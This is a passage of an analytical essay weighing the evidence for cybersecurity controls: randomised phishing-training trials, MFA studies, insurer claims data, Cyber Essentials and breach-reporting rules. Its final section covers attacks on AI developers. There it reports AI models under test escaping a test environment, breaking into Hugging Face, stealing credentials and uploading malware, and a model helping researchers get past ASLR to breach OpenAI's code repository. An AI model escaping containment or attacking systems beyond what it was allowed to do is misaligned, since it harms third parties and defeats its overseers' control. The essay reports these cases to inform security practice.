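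A control that prevents many compromises may therefore prevent few losses. If MFA mainly stops automated attackers who would have used an account to send spam, a 99% drop in compromised accounts could leave the cost of ransomware nearly unchanged. Preventing just a few compromises could also avoid large losses, since one stolen administrator account can cost more than thousands of ordinary ones. None of these studies measures what the compromises cost. Nagle and colleagues suggest linking their data to financial outcomes in future work.

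Providers also see only part of an attack. Microsoft can tell whether someone got into an account it manages, but an intruder who enters through another vendor's VPN and copies files from a local server may never appear in Microsoft's login data. Microsoft's estimate of MFA's effect would not count such an attack, even if the attacker chose the VPN because MFA had blocked the account login.

The providers also have a commercial interest in the results. All six researchers on the 2023 study worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service and makes the authenticator app that did best. Microsoft's security advice can also serve as marketing. For example, *From guidance to action* (Pessner, 2026) promotes the company's Secure Now as a way to decide which controls to put first. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* warns of publication bias, because companies are unlikely to publish studies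 showing that their own products don't work.

This interest is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but not to dismiss them. Google published unflattering results for some of its own checks, including one that stopped only 10% of phishing attempts. Two competing companies reached similar conclusions with different methods, and how MFA stops someone with a stolen password is well understood. The interest matters more for Microsoft's 99.22% figure, because outsiders can't check the step that raised the estimate from about 91%. Microsoft could address this by publishing the size of its random samples and explaining why its reviewers caught so many more of the compromises on accounts with MFA.

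## Randomised trials and evaluations of required controls

In the studies so far, firms and users mostly chose their own controls, so the careful ones may have had both more controls and fewer incidents. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the control by chance. With enough participants, the groups contain about the same share of careful people and attractive targets, and are also similar in ways that nobody has measured. Any later difference between the groups comes from the control or from luck.

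Phishing training suits randomised trials because a single employer can assign thousands of staff to different groups and count who clicks. Employers usually send fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one, so simply comparing staff who saw the lesson with those who didn't is misleading. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that at one large university, 20% of staff who clicked in one test clicked again in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Only the first group had seen the lesson, but everyone in it had also just shown that they were easy to fool, so the gap doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, the paper estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking in the next test by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points,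 compared with the raw gap of 11. In a randomised trial, chance decides beforehand who will see the lesson if they click, so both groups contain about as many people who are easy to fool.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of monthly tests on the same staff, with a baseline test in January before any mandatory training. Without an untrained group for comparison, a lower click rate in December could mean that the training worked or that the December email was easier to spot.

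### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. It analysed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, which sent its staff a fake phishing email in each of eight months of 2023. The centre had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email. In the control group, they saw only an error page. Every email went to people in all five groups.

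| Subject of the fake email | Control group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Before rounding, the average difference is 1.7 percentage points, or about one click in eight. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.86 to 0.95. But the subject of the email mattered far more than the training. The click rate was about 31% for the vacation email and 2% for the password email, so an employer that sent the first in January and the second in December would see its click rate fall by that much without any training.

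The benefit to a whole organisation is smaller still, because an attacker may need only one click. If an attacker sends an average email from this set to ten employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 77% without training and 72% with it. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

One reason for the weak effect is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than others who had been offered one, but this comparison isn't randomised because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because people who completed a static page did no better than those who closed it. That argument isn't conclusive, since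 an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish and may therefore select more conscientious people. When the groups are compared as randomly assigned, the two interactive groups clicked on 12.0% of emails on average and the two static groups on 12.1%.

The annual security course did no better. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Everyone had to take the course, though, so the data can't show how often people who had never taken it would click.

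### Trials at other employers

An earlier and longer trial found that training made employees more vulnerable. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each employee received eight fake emails. Chance decided whether employees would see a training page after falling for one, and separately whether their fake emails would carry a warning that the message looked suspicious. The researchers counted dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site. Each employee appears twice in this table, once for warnings and once for training:

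| Group | Dangerous actions | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 2,994 | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning | 893 | 2.3% |
| No training page | 2,155 | 3.7% |
| Training page | 2,730 | 4.6% |

Employees in the training half took 27% more dangerous actions than those in the other half. The training page could affect only people who had already fallen for one email, and 801 employees in the training half clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. One explanation Lain and colleagues consider is that the page gave staff a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

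Warnings cut dangerous actions by at least two-thirds, a much larger effect than training has had in any trial. They would probably do less in everyday use. In the trial, every fake email sent to the warning groups carried a warning, but a real filter can add warnings only to emails it has flagged as suspicious.

A later trial at a partner company did find a benefit from training, but attributed it to the training's role as a reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees with three fake phishing emails over six weeks. A simple message about the consequences of failing future tests worked at least as well as the training material. Sending the material a day later worked as well as showing it immediately, and rewards for reporting phishing had no visible benefit.

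Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The data are weaker than the title suggests because the control group had only 462 people. The firm had to train most of its staff that year to meet compliance rules. If about 10% of employees clicked, the margin of error on the difference between the groups was nearly three percentage points, so the trial would probably have missed an improvement as large as the one in San Diego.

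The trials are consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, depending on how the employer delivers the training. They don't support the idea that a lesson after a click substantially protects a firm. Research on other kinds of security training has had similar results. A 2024 analysis of 69 studies by researchers at Leiden University, described by Cybersecurity Dive, found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but barely changes behaviour.

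### Why training looks better in claims data

In Marsh McLennan's data, firms that sent fake phishing emails at least once a year had about 43% fewer events than other firms (a signal strength of 1.76). Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents.

The San Diego result suggests that training explains little of such gaps. Suppose every incident starts with a click on a phishing email, each click is equally likely to cause an incident, and training prevents one click in eight. Incidents would then fall by 12.5%, which gives a signal strength of 1.14. The rest of the 1.76 would have to come from something else, most likely other precautions at firms that run phishing tests.

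Training could still help in ways other than reducing clicks. In the 2021 trial, employees with a button for reporting suspicious emails flagged new phishing campaigns so quickly that the company could detect them within minutes. One early report lets the IT department delete the email from everyone else's inbox. But the button worked without any lesson, and Rozema and Davis found no significant increase in reporting among trained staff.

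All of these trials measured behaviour in tests, not breaches. Researchers can get closer to a real attack by hiring people to attack systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise at the University of Oxford, professional penetration testers tried to break into systems with different security controls. The experimenters choose the controls in such an exercise, which removes confounding. But a few testers with an assigned target don't represent criminals well, because criminals can give up and attack a weaker firm.

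### Trials of vulnerability notices

Notices about vulnerabilities are also easy to randomise. A researcher can scan the internet for a flaw, write to a random selection of the affected systems' owners, and scan again later to see who fixed it. In most such experiments, notified owners fix the flaw more often than a control group does, according to *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020).

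Many notices never reach anyone, though. In some experiments, more than half of the emails bounced. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) describes a trial that compared letters with emails, with and without an account of how an attacker could use the flaw. Letters worked better. The evidence is less clear on whether a notice works better when it comes from an authority. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) reports that one study found the sender made a considerable difference, while several others found only a small one.

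Insurers should be good at sending notices, since they know whom to contact and have money at stake, but their published results lack control groups. According to Corvus Insurance's *Q1 Ransomware Report*, policyholders that receive its alerts patch three times as fast as organisations that receive none. But firms that buy cyber insurance and read their insurer's emails might patch quickly even without the alerts.

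Coalition's *It's Official* reports that 98% of its policyholders fixed a flaw in Microsoft Exchange after the company scanned for it, notified those at risk and helped them install the patch. The campaign's effect depends on how many would have fixed the flaw anyway. If 90% would have, the campaign led four-fifths of those who would otherwise have stayed vulnerable to fix it, but if 97% would have, it led only a third of them to do so.

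An insurer could test the effect of phoning customers about flaws without leaving any customer unwarned. It could email everyone and also phone a randomly chosen half, then compare how fast the two halves patched and how often they later claimed. A modest trial could detect a difference in patching speed, but detecting a difference in claims would require a very large one. If 2% of firms claim in a year and the calls cut this to 1.4%, the insurer would need about 7,300 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large insurer such as At-Bay could run a trial of that size, although only customers with the relevant flaws would be useful participants.

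### Cyber Essentials

A requirement can also create a natural experiment, in which researchers compare firms that had to adopt a control with firms the requirement didn't affect. This works only if the two groups were similar beforehand.

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, list its five controls:

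- firewalls
- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords
- user access control, including MFA
- malware protection
- security update management, which means installing patches regularly

Firms need the certificate to bid for some government contracts, but other firms apply voluntarily. The UK government promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. If the controls caused the whole difference, their signal strength would be 12.5, more than twice the score for hardening in Marsh McLennan's data.

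Much of the gap probably reflects which firms get certified. A firm that applies is likely to have someone who cares about security, and it must fix its failings before it can pass. Size may also matter. In SecurityScorecard's data, the largest firms were about six times as likely to have an incident as the smallest. In the extreme case where all certified firms were in the smallest group and uncertified firms were split evenly between the smallest and largest, certified firms would have about 70% fewer incidents even if the scheme had no effect.

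The government's impact evaluation, published in 2024, relied largely on surveys and interviews, which are better at showing what firms think of the scheme than whether it prevents attacks. A stronger test would follow firms that had to get certified to keep a government contract, and compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar firms without such a contract.

In a 2019 study discussed in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Such and colleagues examined what the five controls could block in principle. They invented four firms and their networks and drew a random sample of 200 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 137 could have affected the firms, and the five controls at least partly mitigated 135 of them (98.5%).

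This is weak evidence of how many attacks the controls would stop. The study assumed that firms installed patches promptly, but prompt patching is one of the five controls and many firms fail at it. It also sampled vulnerabilities at random, while attackers concentrate on the few that work best.

Badva and colleagues instead started from real attacks, using a security company's reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to reconstruct. For each step of an attack, they asked which control could have blocked it. They judged that the five controls alone would have been enough in 25 of the 45 incidents when they considered only the earliest steps of the intrusion, but in 17 when they considered the whole first phase of the attack. The other 28 also needed something outside the scheme, such as logging or staff education. Firewalls and secure configuration were each relevant in 39 incidents,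 but patching in only 19.

These figures may be too low because the sample leaves out attacks that the five controls stopped before they became incidents. They may also be too high, because a control that could block a step won't always do so. For example, the researchers judged staff education effective in 23 of the 45 incidents, but the phishing trials suggest it would have prevented only a few of them.

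### Deadlines for known exploited vulnerabilities

In 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 (BOD 22-01), which set deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix the vulnerabilities on CISA's public list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. The list directs effort to the small share of flaws that attackers use, and *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* names it as a successful policy.

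Measuring the order's effect on patching requires a comparison with organisations it doesn't bind. Suppose agencies' average time to fix a listed flaw fell from 60 days to 25 after the order, while private firms' average fell from 60 to 45. The firms' improvement suggests that agencies would have become 15 days faster without the order, and that the order accounts for the other 20 days. The true effect might be larger, because private firms can also use the list and may have patched faster as a result.

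It is harder to show that faster patching led to fewer breaches. A flaw joins the list only after attackers have begun to use it, so an intruder may already be inside an agency before the deadline is set, and installing the patch won't remove that intruder. There are also only about 100 agencies. At the 9.6% yearly event rate of the firms in Marsh McLennan's data, they would have about ten events a year. A 30% reduction would leave about seven, but chance alone could easily change the count by three from one year to the next.

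Investigations of individual breaches would be more useful than a yearly total. If intruders often got in through listed flaws that an agency had not patched by the deadline, stricter enforcement would probably help. If they mostly got in before the deadline, CISA would need to set shorter deadlines. The case for deadlines rests mainly on how patches work and on the link between slow patching and insurance claims.

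### Insurers' conditions of cover

From about 2020, many insurers responded to ransomware losses by imposing a broader requirement, making MFA and EDR conditions of cover. They had little data to base this on. Slides published by NAIC (2024), the association of US state insurance regulators, quote an insurer who, after the 2020 losses, overhauled their company's approach to ransomware "from my understanding and not from real data".

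Adoption rose, and at least 90% of firms in Marsh McLennan's second study had each control. Ransomware fell at first, but by 2025 its frequency among At-Bay's policyholders had almost returned to the 2021 level. Insurers' conditions may still have worked, because attackers shifted to VPNs and there might have been far more attacks without MFA and EDR. But the earlier fall is weak evidence that they worked, since attackers' activity also changes for reasons unrelated to insurance.

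An insurer's claim rate can also fall because its customers change. Suppose it covers 8,000 firms with MFA, of which 2% claim each year, and 2,000 without it, of which 4% claim. The overall rate is 2.4%. The insurer then makes MFA a condition of cover. The better-run half of the 2,000, which have a claim rate of 3%, install it, and the other half, which have a rate of 5%, leave. Even if MFA has no effect, the insurer's overall rate falls to 2.1%. The firms that left are as likely to suffer an attack as before, but their losses no longer appear in the insurer's data.

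Insurers gain whether a condition of coverage makes firms safer or only drives risky ones away. In Canadian Underwriter's *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (2025), an insurance executive says his company looks for firms that won't file a claim, not for secure ones. Coalition's *Taking responsibility in the age of non stop CVEs* describes how some insurers exclude losses from flaws that a customer failed to patch. Such an exclusion reduces what the insurer pays even if it doesn't prevent any attacks.

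Firms may also report meeting a condition but leave gaps in practice. According to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, the researcher Daniel Woods found that stolen logins and a lack of enforced MFA were the root cause of around 40% to 60% of incidents. Since nearly all insured firms now report having MFA, most of these incidents probably involved gaps in its coverage. Insurers could check for such gaps on the VPNs and firewalls that attackers target.

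Insurers' records would allow a better test of the security conditions in their policies. Policies usually last a year and renew on different dates. A firm that renewed in the month before an insurer introduced a condition did not have to comply for most of another year, while one that renewed in the month after had to comply at once. The renewal date has little to do with how well a firm manages its security, so comparing the two groups' losses over those months would come close to a randomised trial. The insurer would also need to find out what happened to the firms that left instead of complying.

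## Reviews of the whole evidence and the reasons it stays thin

Each kind of study has its own weakness, so a control that does well in several kinds of study is a safer choice than one that does well in a single dataset. Several researchers have therefore tried to review the evidence as a whole.

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, searched the academic literature to find which interventions reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". (A SoK, or "systematisation of knowledge", is a type of review article in computer security.) They also showed how simple statistics can mislead by linking higher security spending or installing updates with more compromises. Spending can show this pattern because heavily targeted firms, such as banks, often spend the most.

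They propose separating threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much there is to attack) from security. Studies that accounted for both found that security helped explain who was compromised, especially when they measured security in several ways. The academic evidence in 2021 therefore suggested that good security helps, but did not show which parts help most.

### A ranking from 18 studies

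*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, by Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, reviewed the evidence again using studies collected in 2023. It added industry reports, because insurers and security companies know about losses that never become public. Each study had to cover real systems facing real attackers, test a security control, and measure an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation. Woods and Seymour dropped studies from before 2017 because ransomware had changed the threat. This left 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia.

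The studies contained 128 coefficients, each describing how one variable relates to an outcome. Woods and Seymour couldn't average them because the studies used different measures. One gave a risk ratio for insurance claims, another a correlation with botnet infections, and another a saving in dollars per breach. Instead, they compared the controls' ranks and looked for those that repeatedly came near the top.

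Reducing the attack surface ranked first and patching second, while no off-the-shelf product stood out. MFA protected single accounts almost completely but had a weak effect for whole firms. Monitoring and access management seemed to help, but few studies had tested them.

A control's rank depends on which other controls a study tested. Patching did well in studies based on scans, which couldn't detect backups, administrator rights or how many laptops had EDR, so those studies don't show that patching matters more than these controls. Three of the 18 studies use Marsh McLennan's claims data from overlapping years, so an unusual year at that broker could affect all three.

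Attack surface's ranking as the strongest predictor of incidents also partly reflects company size. Woods and Seymour distinguish the part of the attack surface that a firm can remove, such as an unneeded open port, from the part that comes with being large, but they cite evidence about both to support the ranking. Since a firm can't sensibly cut its revenue to avoid attacks, the case for hardening rests on the narrower results for configuration tools, open ports and exposed services.

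A rival ranking shows how much the choice of sources matters. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from CACR, a research centre at Indiana University, was written to give local governments a short list of safeguards. CACR discarded sources with undocumented methods, which left three, from the Center for Internet Security, Microsoft and Australia's signals intelligence agency. It gave each safeguard a point for every source that supported it. Of the 12 top safeguards, three require MFA and one requires isolated backups, but none requires patching software. When CACR applied the same method to six sources on industrial equipment, the resulting 22 safeguards included fixing known vulnerabilities at least monthly.

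Woods and Seymour conclude more broadly that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Patching speed measures how well administrators do a continuing job, and MFA loses much of its value if a firm leaves some accounts out. Their evidence was indirect because it came mostly from comparing different studies. Marsh McLennan later provided more direct evidence, finding that breaches become less likely as EDR covers more of a firm's computers.

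Both authors have ties to the insurer Coalition. Woods had worked there for seven months when the journal received the review; The Org's *Daniel Woods* gives his start date as January 2023. Lawfare's *Sezaneh Seymour* lists Seymour as Coalition's vice president and head of regulatory risk and policy. They declare no conflict of interest, although one of the review's 18 studies is Coalition's own claims report. They argue that commercial bias is unlikely to explain their main results, because patching and hardening are hard to sell. That argument works well for companies that sell security products, but less well for Coalition, which scans its customers for exposed and unpatched systems.

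### Whether weak evidence counts against mandates

The review's abstract says that policies mandating specific controls "are unlikely to result in risk reduction", but its conclusion says only that the review found no evidence to support such mandates. None of the 18 studies compared firms that had to adopt a control with firms that didn't have to, so they don't show whether a mandate would reduce risk.

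The better argument for the stronger claim is that a firm may install a control badly if it only wants to satisfy a rule. Suppose MFA halves a firm's yearly risk of an incident from 10% to 5%, but only if it covers every account. Of 10,000 firms, 1,000 have no MFA, 4,500 cover some accounts and 4,500 cover all of them. Together they have 775 incidents a year. A rule that accepts any use of MFA would leave that total unchanged, because the 1,000 firms could comply by covering a few accounts. If the rule requires MFA on every account and someone checks, the total falls by about 35%, to 500.

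Poor implementation is therefore a stronger reason to write rules about coverage and verify them than to have no rules. Woods and Seymour also accept "mandates and/or nudges" towards secure processes and outcomes. One of the successes they praise, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, came with binding deadlines for federal agencies. They object mainly to blanket rules, such as patching every flaw within a set number of days, which would waste effort on the 95% of flaws that attackers never use.

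Wasted effort is a serious objection, because an IT team that spends a week on a useless requirement has a week less for useful work. A requirement can also backfire. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), a think tank report on measuring cybersecurity, cites older password guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which recommended complex characters and frequent resets. The advice seemed sensible but worked out worse than expected. The case for a mandate is strongest where a control takes little money and staff time and has a clear technical reason to work, even if nobody knows the size of the benefit.

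### The evidence for each control

The next table shows Marsh McLennan's comparisons of firms with and without each control alongside other kinds of evidence. Confidence is higher where different kinds of evidence agree and how the control stops an attack is well understood.

| Control | Marsh McLennan's comparison of firms | Other evidence | Likely effect and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 82% fewer events, but only 4% of firms lacked it | Claims or incidents 3 to 8 times as likely with remote desktop open to the internet | Fewer incidents: high confidence. Size: uncertain |
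| Patching | 36% fewer events with a seven-day target for critical flaws | Among the best predictors of claims in external scans | Fewer incidents: high confidence. Size: uncertain |
| MFA | 31% fewer events when applied broadly | Stopped 98.6% of attacks on accounts with leaked passwords | Fewer incidents: high confidence. Size: very large for an account, uncertain for a firm |
| EDR | 10% lower likelihood of a breach for each extra quarter of computers covered | Many ransomware victims had it, but the share among other firms is unknown | Fewer or smaller incidents: moderate confidence. Size: uncertain |
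| MDR | 36% fewer events with a round-the-clock monitoring team | The only Akira victims to escape full encryption had it, but their number is unknown | Smaller incidents: low to moderate confidence. Size: unknown |
| Backups | Not tested | 11% of Dutch victims with fully recoverable backups paid a ransom, against 58% with unrecoverable ones | Cheaper recovery from encryption: high confidence. Size: uncertain. No protection against theft |
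| Training | 43% fewer events with yearly phishing tests | Trials found anything from one-eighth fewer clicks to 27% more dangerous actions | Small benefit or small harm: moderate confidence |
| Response planning | 13% fewer events with regular rehearsals | Third among the factors that IBM associates with cheaper breaches | Lower costs: low to moderate confidence. Size: unknown |

The randomised trials are a good reason not to rank training above both patching and MFA, although Marsh McLennan's figures alone would support that ranking. The table also has no reliable estimate of how much any of these controls would cut a typical firm's total losses, so a regulator could defend a list of sensible minimum controls but would struggle to quantify the benefit of each.

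### Why insurers and researchers know so little

Researchers tend to study what they can measure from outside a firm. External scans can't measure access management, and only two of the 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review provided evidence on it.

Insurers know what their customers said about their controls and what they later lost, but they compete on pricing risk, so they have little reason to share the data. Brokers produced most of the insurance studies in the review, since they see claims from many insurers. Insurers that do publish often give a striking ratio without the counts used to calculate it. Woods and Seymour suspect that traditional insurers also lacked the expertise to collect useful data about controls. Their reason is that Coalition and At-Bay published findings when both were less than eight years old.

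Lawyers keep much of the remaining evidence out of reach. After a breach, many US firms call a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators so that their findings can be legally protected. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and can extend to consultants who help the lawyer give advice. Work-product immunity protects material that a firm or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Without either protection, customers suing the firm may be able to obtain the investigators' account of what it did wrong.

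*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Two court rulings, including a 2020 decision on a breach at the bank Capital One, had made lawyers less confident that they could keep such reports confidential. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most a quarter did afterwards.

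Insurers "virtually never" received written findings, even for breaches they were paying for. Lawyers usually briefed them by phone, and one broker described slides that insurers couldn't keep or photograph. Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if a lawsuit succeeded. Some admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a forensic report.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and courts or insurers may have changed their approach since 2022. But lawyers, investigators and insurers gave similar accounts despite having different interests.

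The reports that do exist are also a biased sample. Lawyers were more willing to commission one when the victim had strong security, and less willing when the findings would be embarrassing. Suppose that 60% of all firms have a control, but only 30 of 100 victims do. The control is then associated with about 71% less risk. If lawyers commission reports on half of the 30 victims with the control and a tenth of the 70 without it, researchers will see 15 reports on firms with the control and seven on firms without it, and the control will appear to raise the risk by about 43%.

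Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of breach investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring victims to disclose specific forensic evidence. Investigators could then write frank advice for the victim, and outsiders would still learn how the attacker got in.

### What mandatory reports would add

Congress passed a disclosure requirement in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but it depends on a detailed rule from CISA that is more than a year late. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

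Under the act, organisations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Poireault (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine feature *US*, cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. CISA expected more than 200,000 reports and a total cost of over $2.6 billion by 2033 (King & Spalding, *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*, 2024), which works out to roughly $13,000 per report.

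The proposed rule would require victims to describe the defences they had in place before the incident, according to the National Law Review. If the final rule keeps this requirement, CISA will have a large collection of attack reports that also describe the victims' controls. The collection would include firms without insurance. Lawyers could not simply decide against filing a report, though they could still make the description as brief and flattering as the rule allows.

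Reports from victims alone don't show how common each control is among organisations that had no incident, and At-Bay's figure for EDR has the same gap. CISA could fill it by asking the same questions of a random sample of covered organisations with no incident. Suppose that 2,000 victims and 2,000 other organisations answer, and that 86% of the victims and 90% of the others had EDR. The odds ratio would be 0.68, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.83, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference even though few organisations lack EDR. Researchers would still have to deal with confounding, but a sample this large would let them compare organisations of the same size and industry.

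Early reports will also contain little information about losses, because a victim may not know within 72 hours how the attacker got in, and lawsuits can take years. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that victims report the impact in a consistent form and update it, and that one federal body compile and publish the results. It compares this role to that of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures unemployment. The government now mostly tracks whether agencies have carried out its cybersecurity plans. When auditors criticised the 2023 national strategy for lacking measures of outcomes, the White House's cyber office replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

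The Atlantic Council wants harm to be the main measure of success, while Woods and Böhme warn that studying harm alone "breeds fatalism". Without figures for harm, nobody can tell whether fewer infected computers means smaller losses. But a national total for losses could fall because the police broke up a ransomware gang, and rise again when another took its place, with no change in anyone's defences. To learn which controls work, researchers need harm and controls recorded for the same organisations, along with some measure of how heavily attackers targeted them.

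Researchers outside government may not get access to the incident reports that victims file under CIRCIA. The law limits the reports' use as evidence in enforcement and exempts them from public-records requests. These protections should make victims more candid, but researchers will depend on what CISA chooses to release. Woods and Seymour suggest publishing the data with identifying details removed, but a large attack on a well-known hospital or pipeline may be recognisable even without a name.

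## Attacks on AI developers and how far other firms' results carry over

None of the studies so far covers AI developers separately. The public record of attacks on them is short and includes a leak, a trade-secret prosecution and several intrusions. These cases can't show how much a control lowers the risk, but most show which control was missing.

### Leaks by people with access

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the public internet forum 4chan. Meta vetted applicants, but an approved researcher could pass the files on without anyone breaking into the company, and neither patching nor MFA would have prevented that. Meta could have kept control of the weights by letting researchers use the model on its own computers.

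In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with taking trade secrets about AI while employed there and passing them to two companies in China, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. According to the indictment, the secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. Ding allegedly pasted text from internal files into a notes app on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

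Ding had a valid login, so MFA would not have stopped him. Google lacked an alarm for authorised users who copy too much. It later found the uploads in its network records, which provided evidence but had not triggered a warning. His method of pasting text into notes works only for documents. A file of model weights can take up a terabyte, so an alarm on large transfers is more likely to catch someone copying it.

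### Intruders and suppliers

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal chat forum at OpenAI and obtained details about the company's technologies, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI told its staff that April but not outside authorities. Executives reasoned that the hacker hadn't reached the systems that host the company's AI (Hollingworth, 2024, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*). If they were right, keeping those systems separate from the messaging system worked. OpenAI hasn't said how the hacker got in, so outsiders can't tell which control failed.

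Much more is known about an intrusion at OpenAI that became public in September 2026. Three researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to get from OpenAI's public help forum into an internal code repository. They reported the flaws, proved their access with a harmless proposed code change and went no further, according to The Hacker News (2026). Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers as dating the attack to July 25.

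*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the steps, though it gives dates in June. The forum ran on software from a supplier, Discourse, which used an open-source tool called libheif to process images. The tool's developers had fixed a serious flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix, so a malicious image could run an attacker's code on the forum.

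The researchers wrote their first attempt with Claude Opus 4.8. It failed because OpenAI's forum used ASLR, a protection that scatters a program's data across random memory locations. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way around the protection. A configuration mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which gives staff one login for many services, then let the researchers take over an employee's account and reach the code.

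The missing controls were patching at the supplier and hardening at OpenAI. ASLR gave OpenAI one extra day. OpenAI fixed its own flaw within 14 hours of the report, but that doesn't show it would have noticed a quiet intruder without a report. The case also shows a weakness of questionnaires, since a firm in OpenAI's position could truthfully say that it installs every available patch within a week even if its supplier is a year behind on patching.

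A supplier can also lose data that a developer has sent it. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some users of its developer platform from Mixpanel, which provided web analytics. Stronger controls inside OpenAI would not have stopped the theft, but sending Mixpanel less data would have reduced the loss.

State hackers also exploit simple security gaps. Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 that a Russian state group had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked MFA and gone on to read senior executives' email. The same gap in coverage weakens MFA at ordinary firms.

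### AI models as intruders

In several 2026 cases, the intruder was an AI model being tested. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), they reached four accounts, but security researchers called the attack noisy and stoppable. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in third-party software in the company's own test infrastructure weeks earlier.

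Three of Anthropic's models also attacked real systems, stealing login credentials and uploading malware. A "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator had left them with internet access, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Anthropic's tests lacked isolation, meaning a network with no route to the internet. OpenAI had a barrier, but its model found a previously unknown flaw in it.

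Most of these failures had ordinary causes, such as an old flaw, a bad setting or an account without MFA, which is a good reason for AI developers to get the basics right. The failures are weaker evidence that advanced attacks are rare, because researchers publish their own break-ins and noisy attacks attract attention, while skilled spies try to keep their attacks from becoming public.

### How little zero thefts prove

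The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. The LLaMA files leaked through Meta's sharing programme, and the Hacktron researchers reached code but not weights.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is close to zero. Suppose that six developers have had weights worth stealing for five years each, or 30 developer-years in total. If the chance of a theft is *p* per developer per year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that reasonably fits the data is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

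(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 30 = 10%

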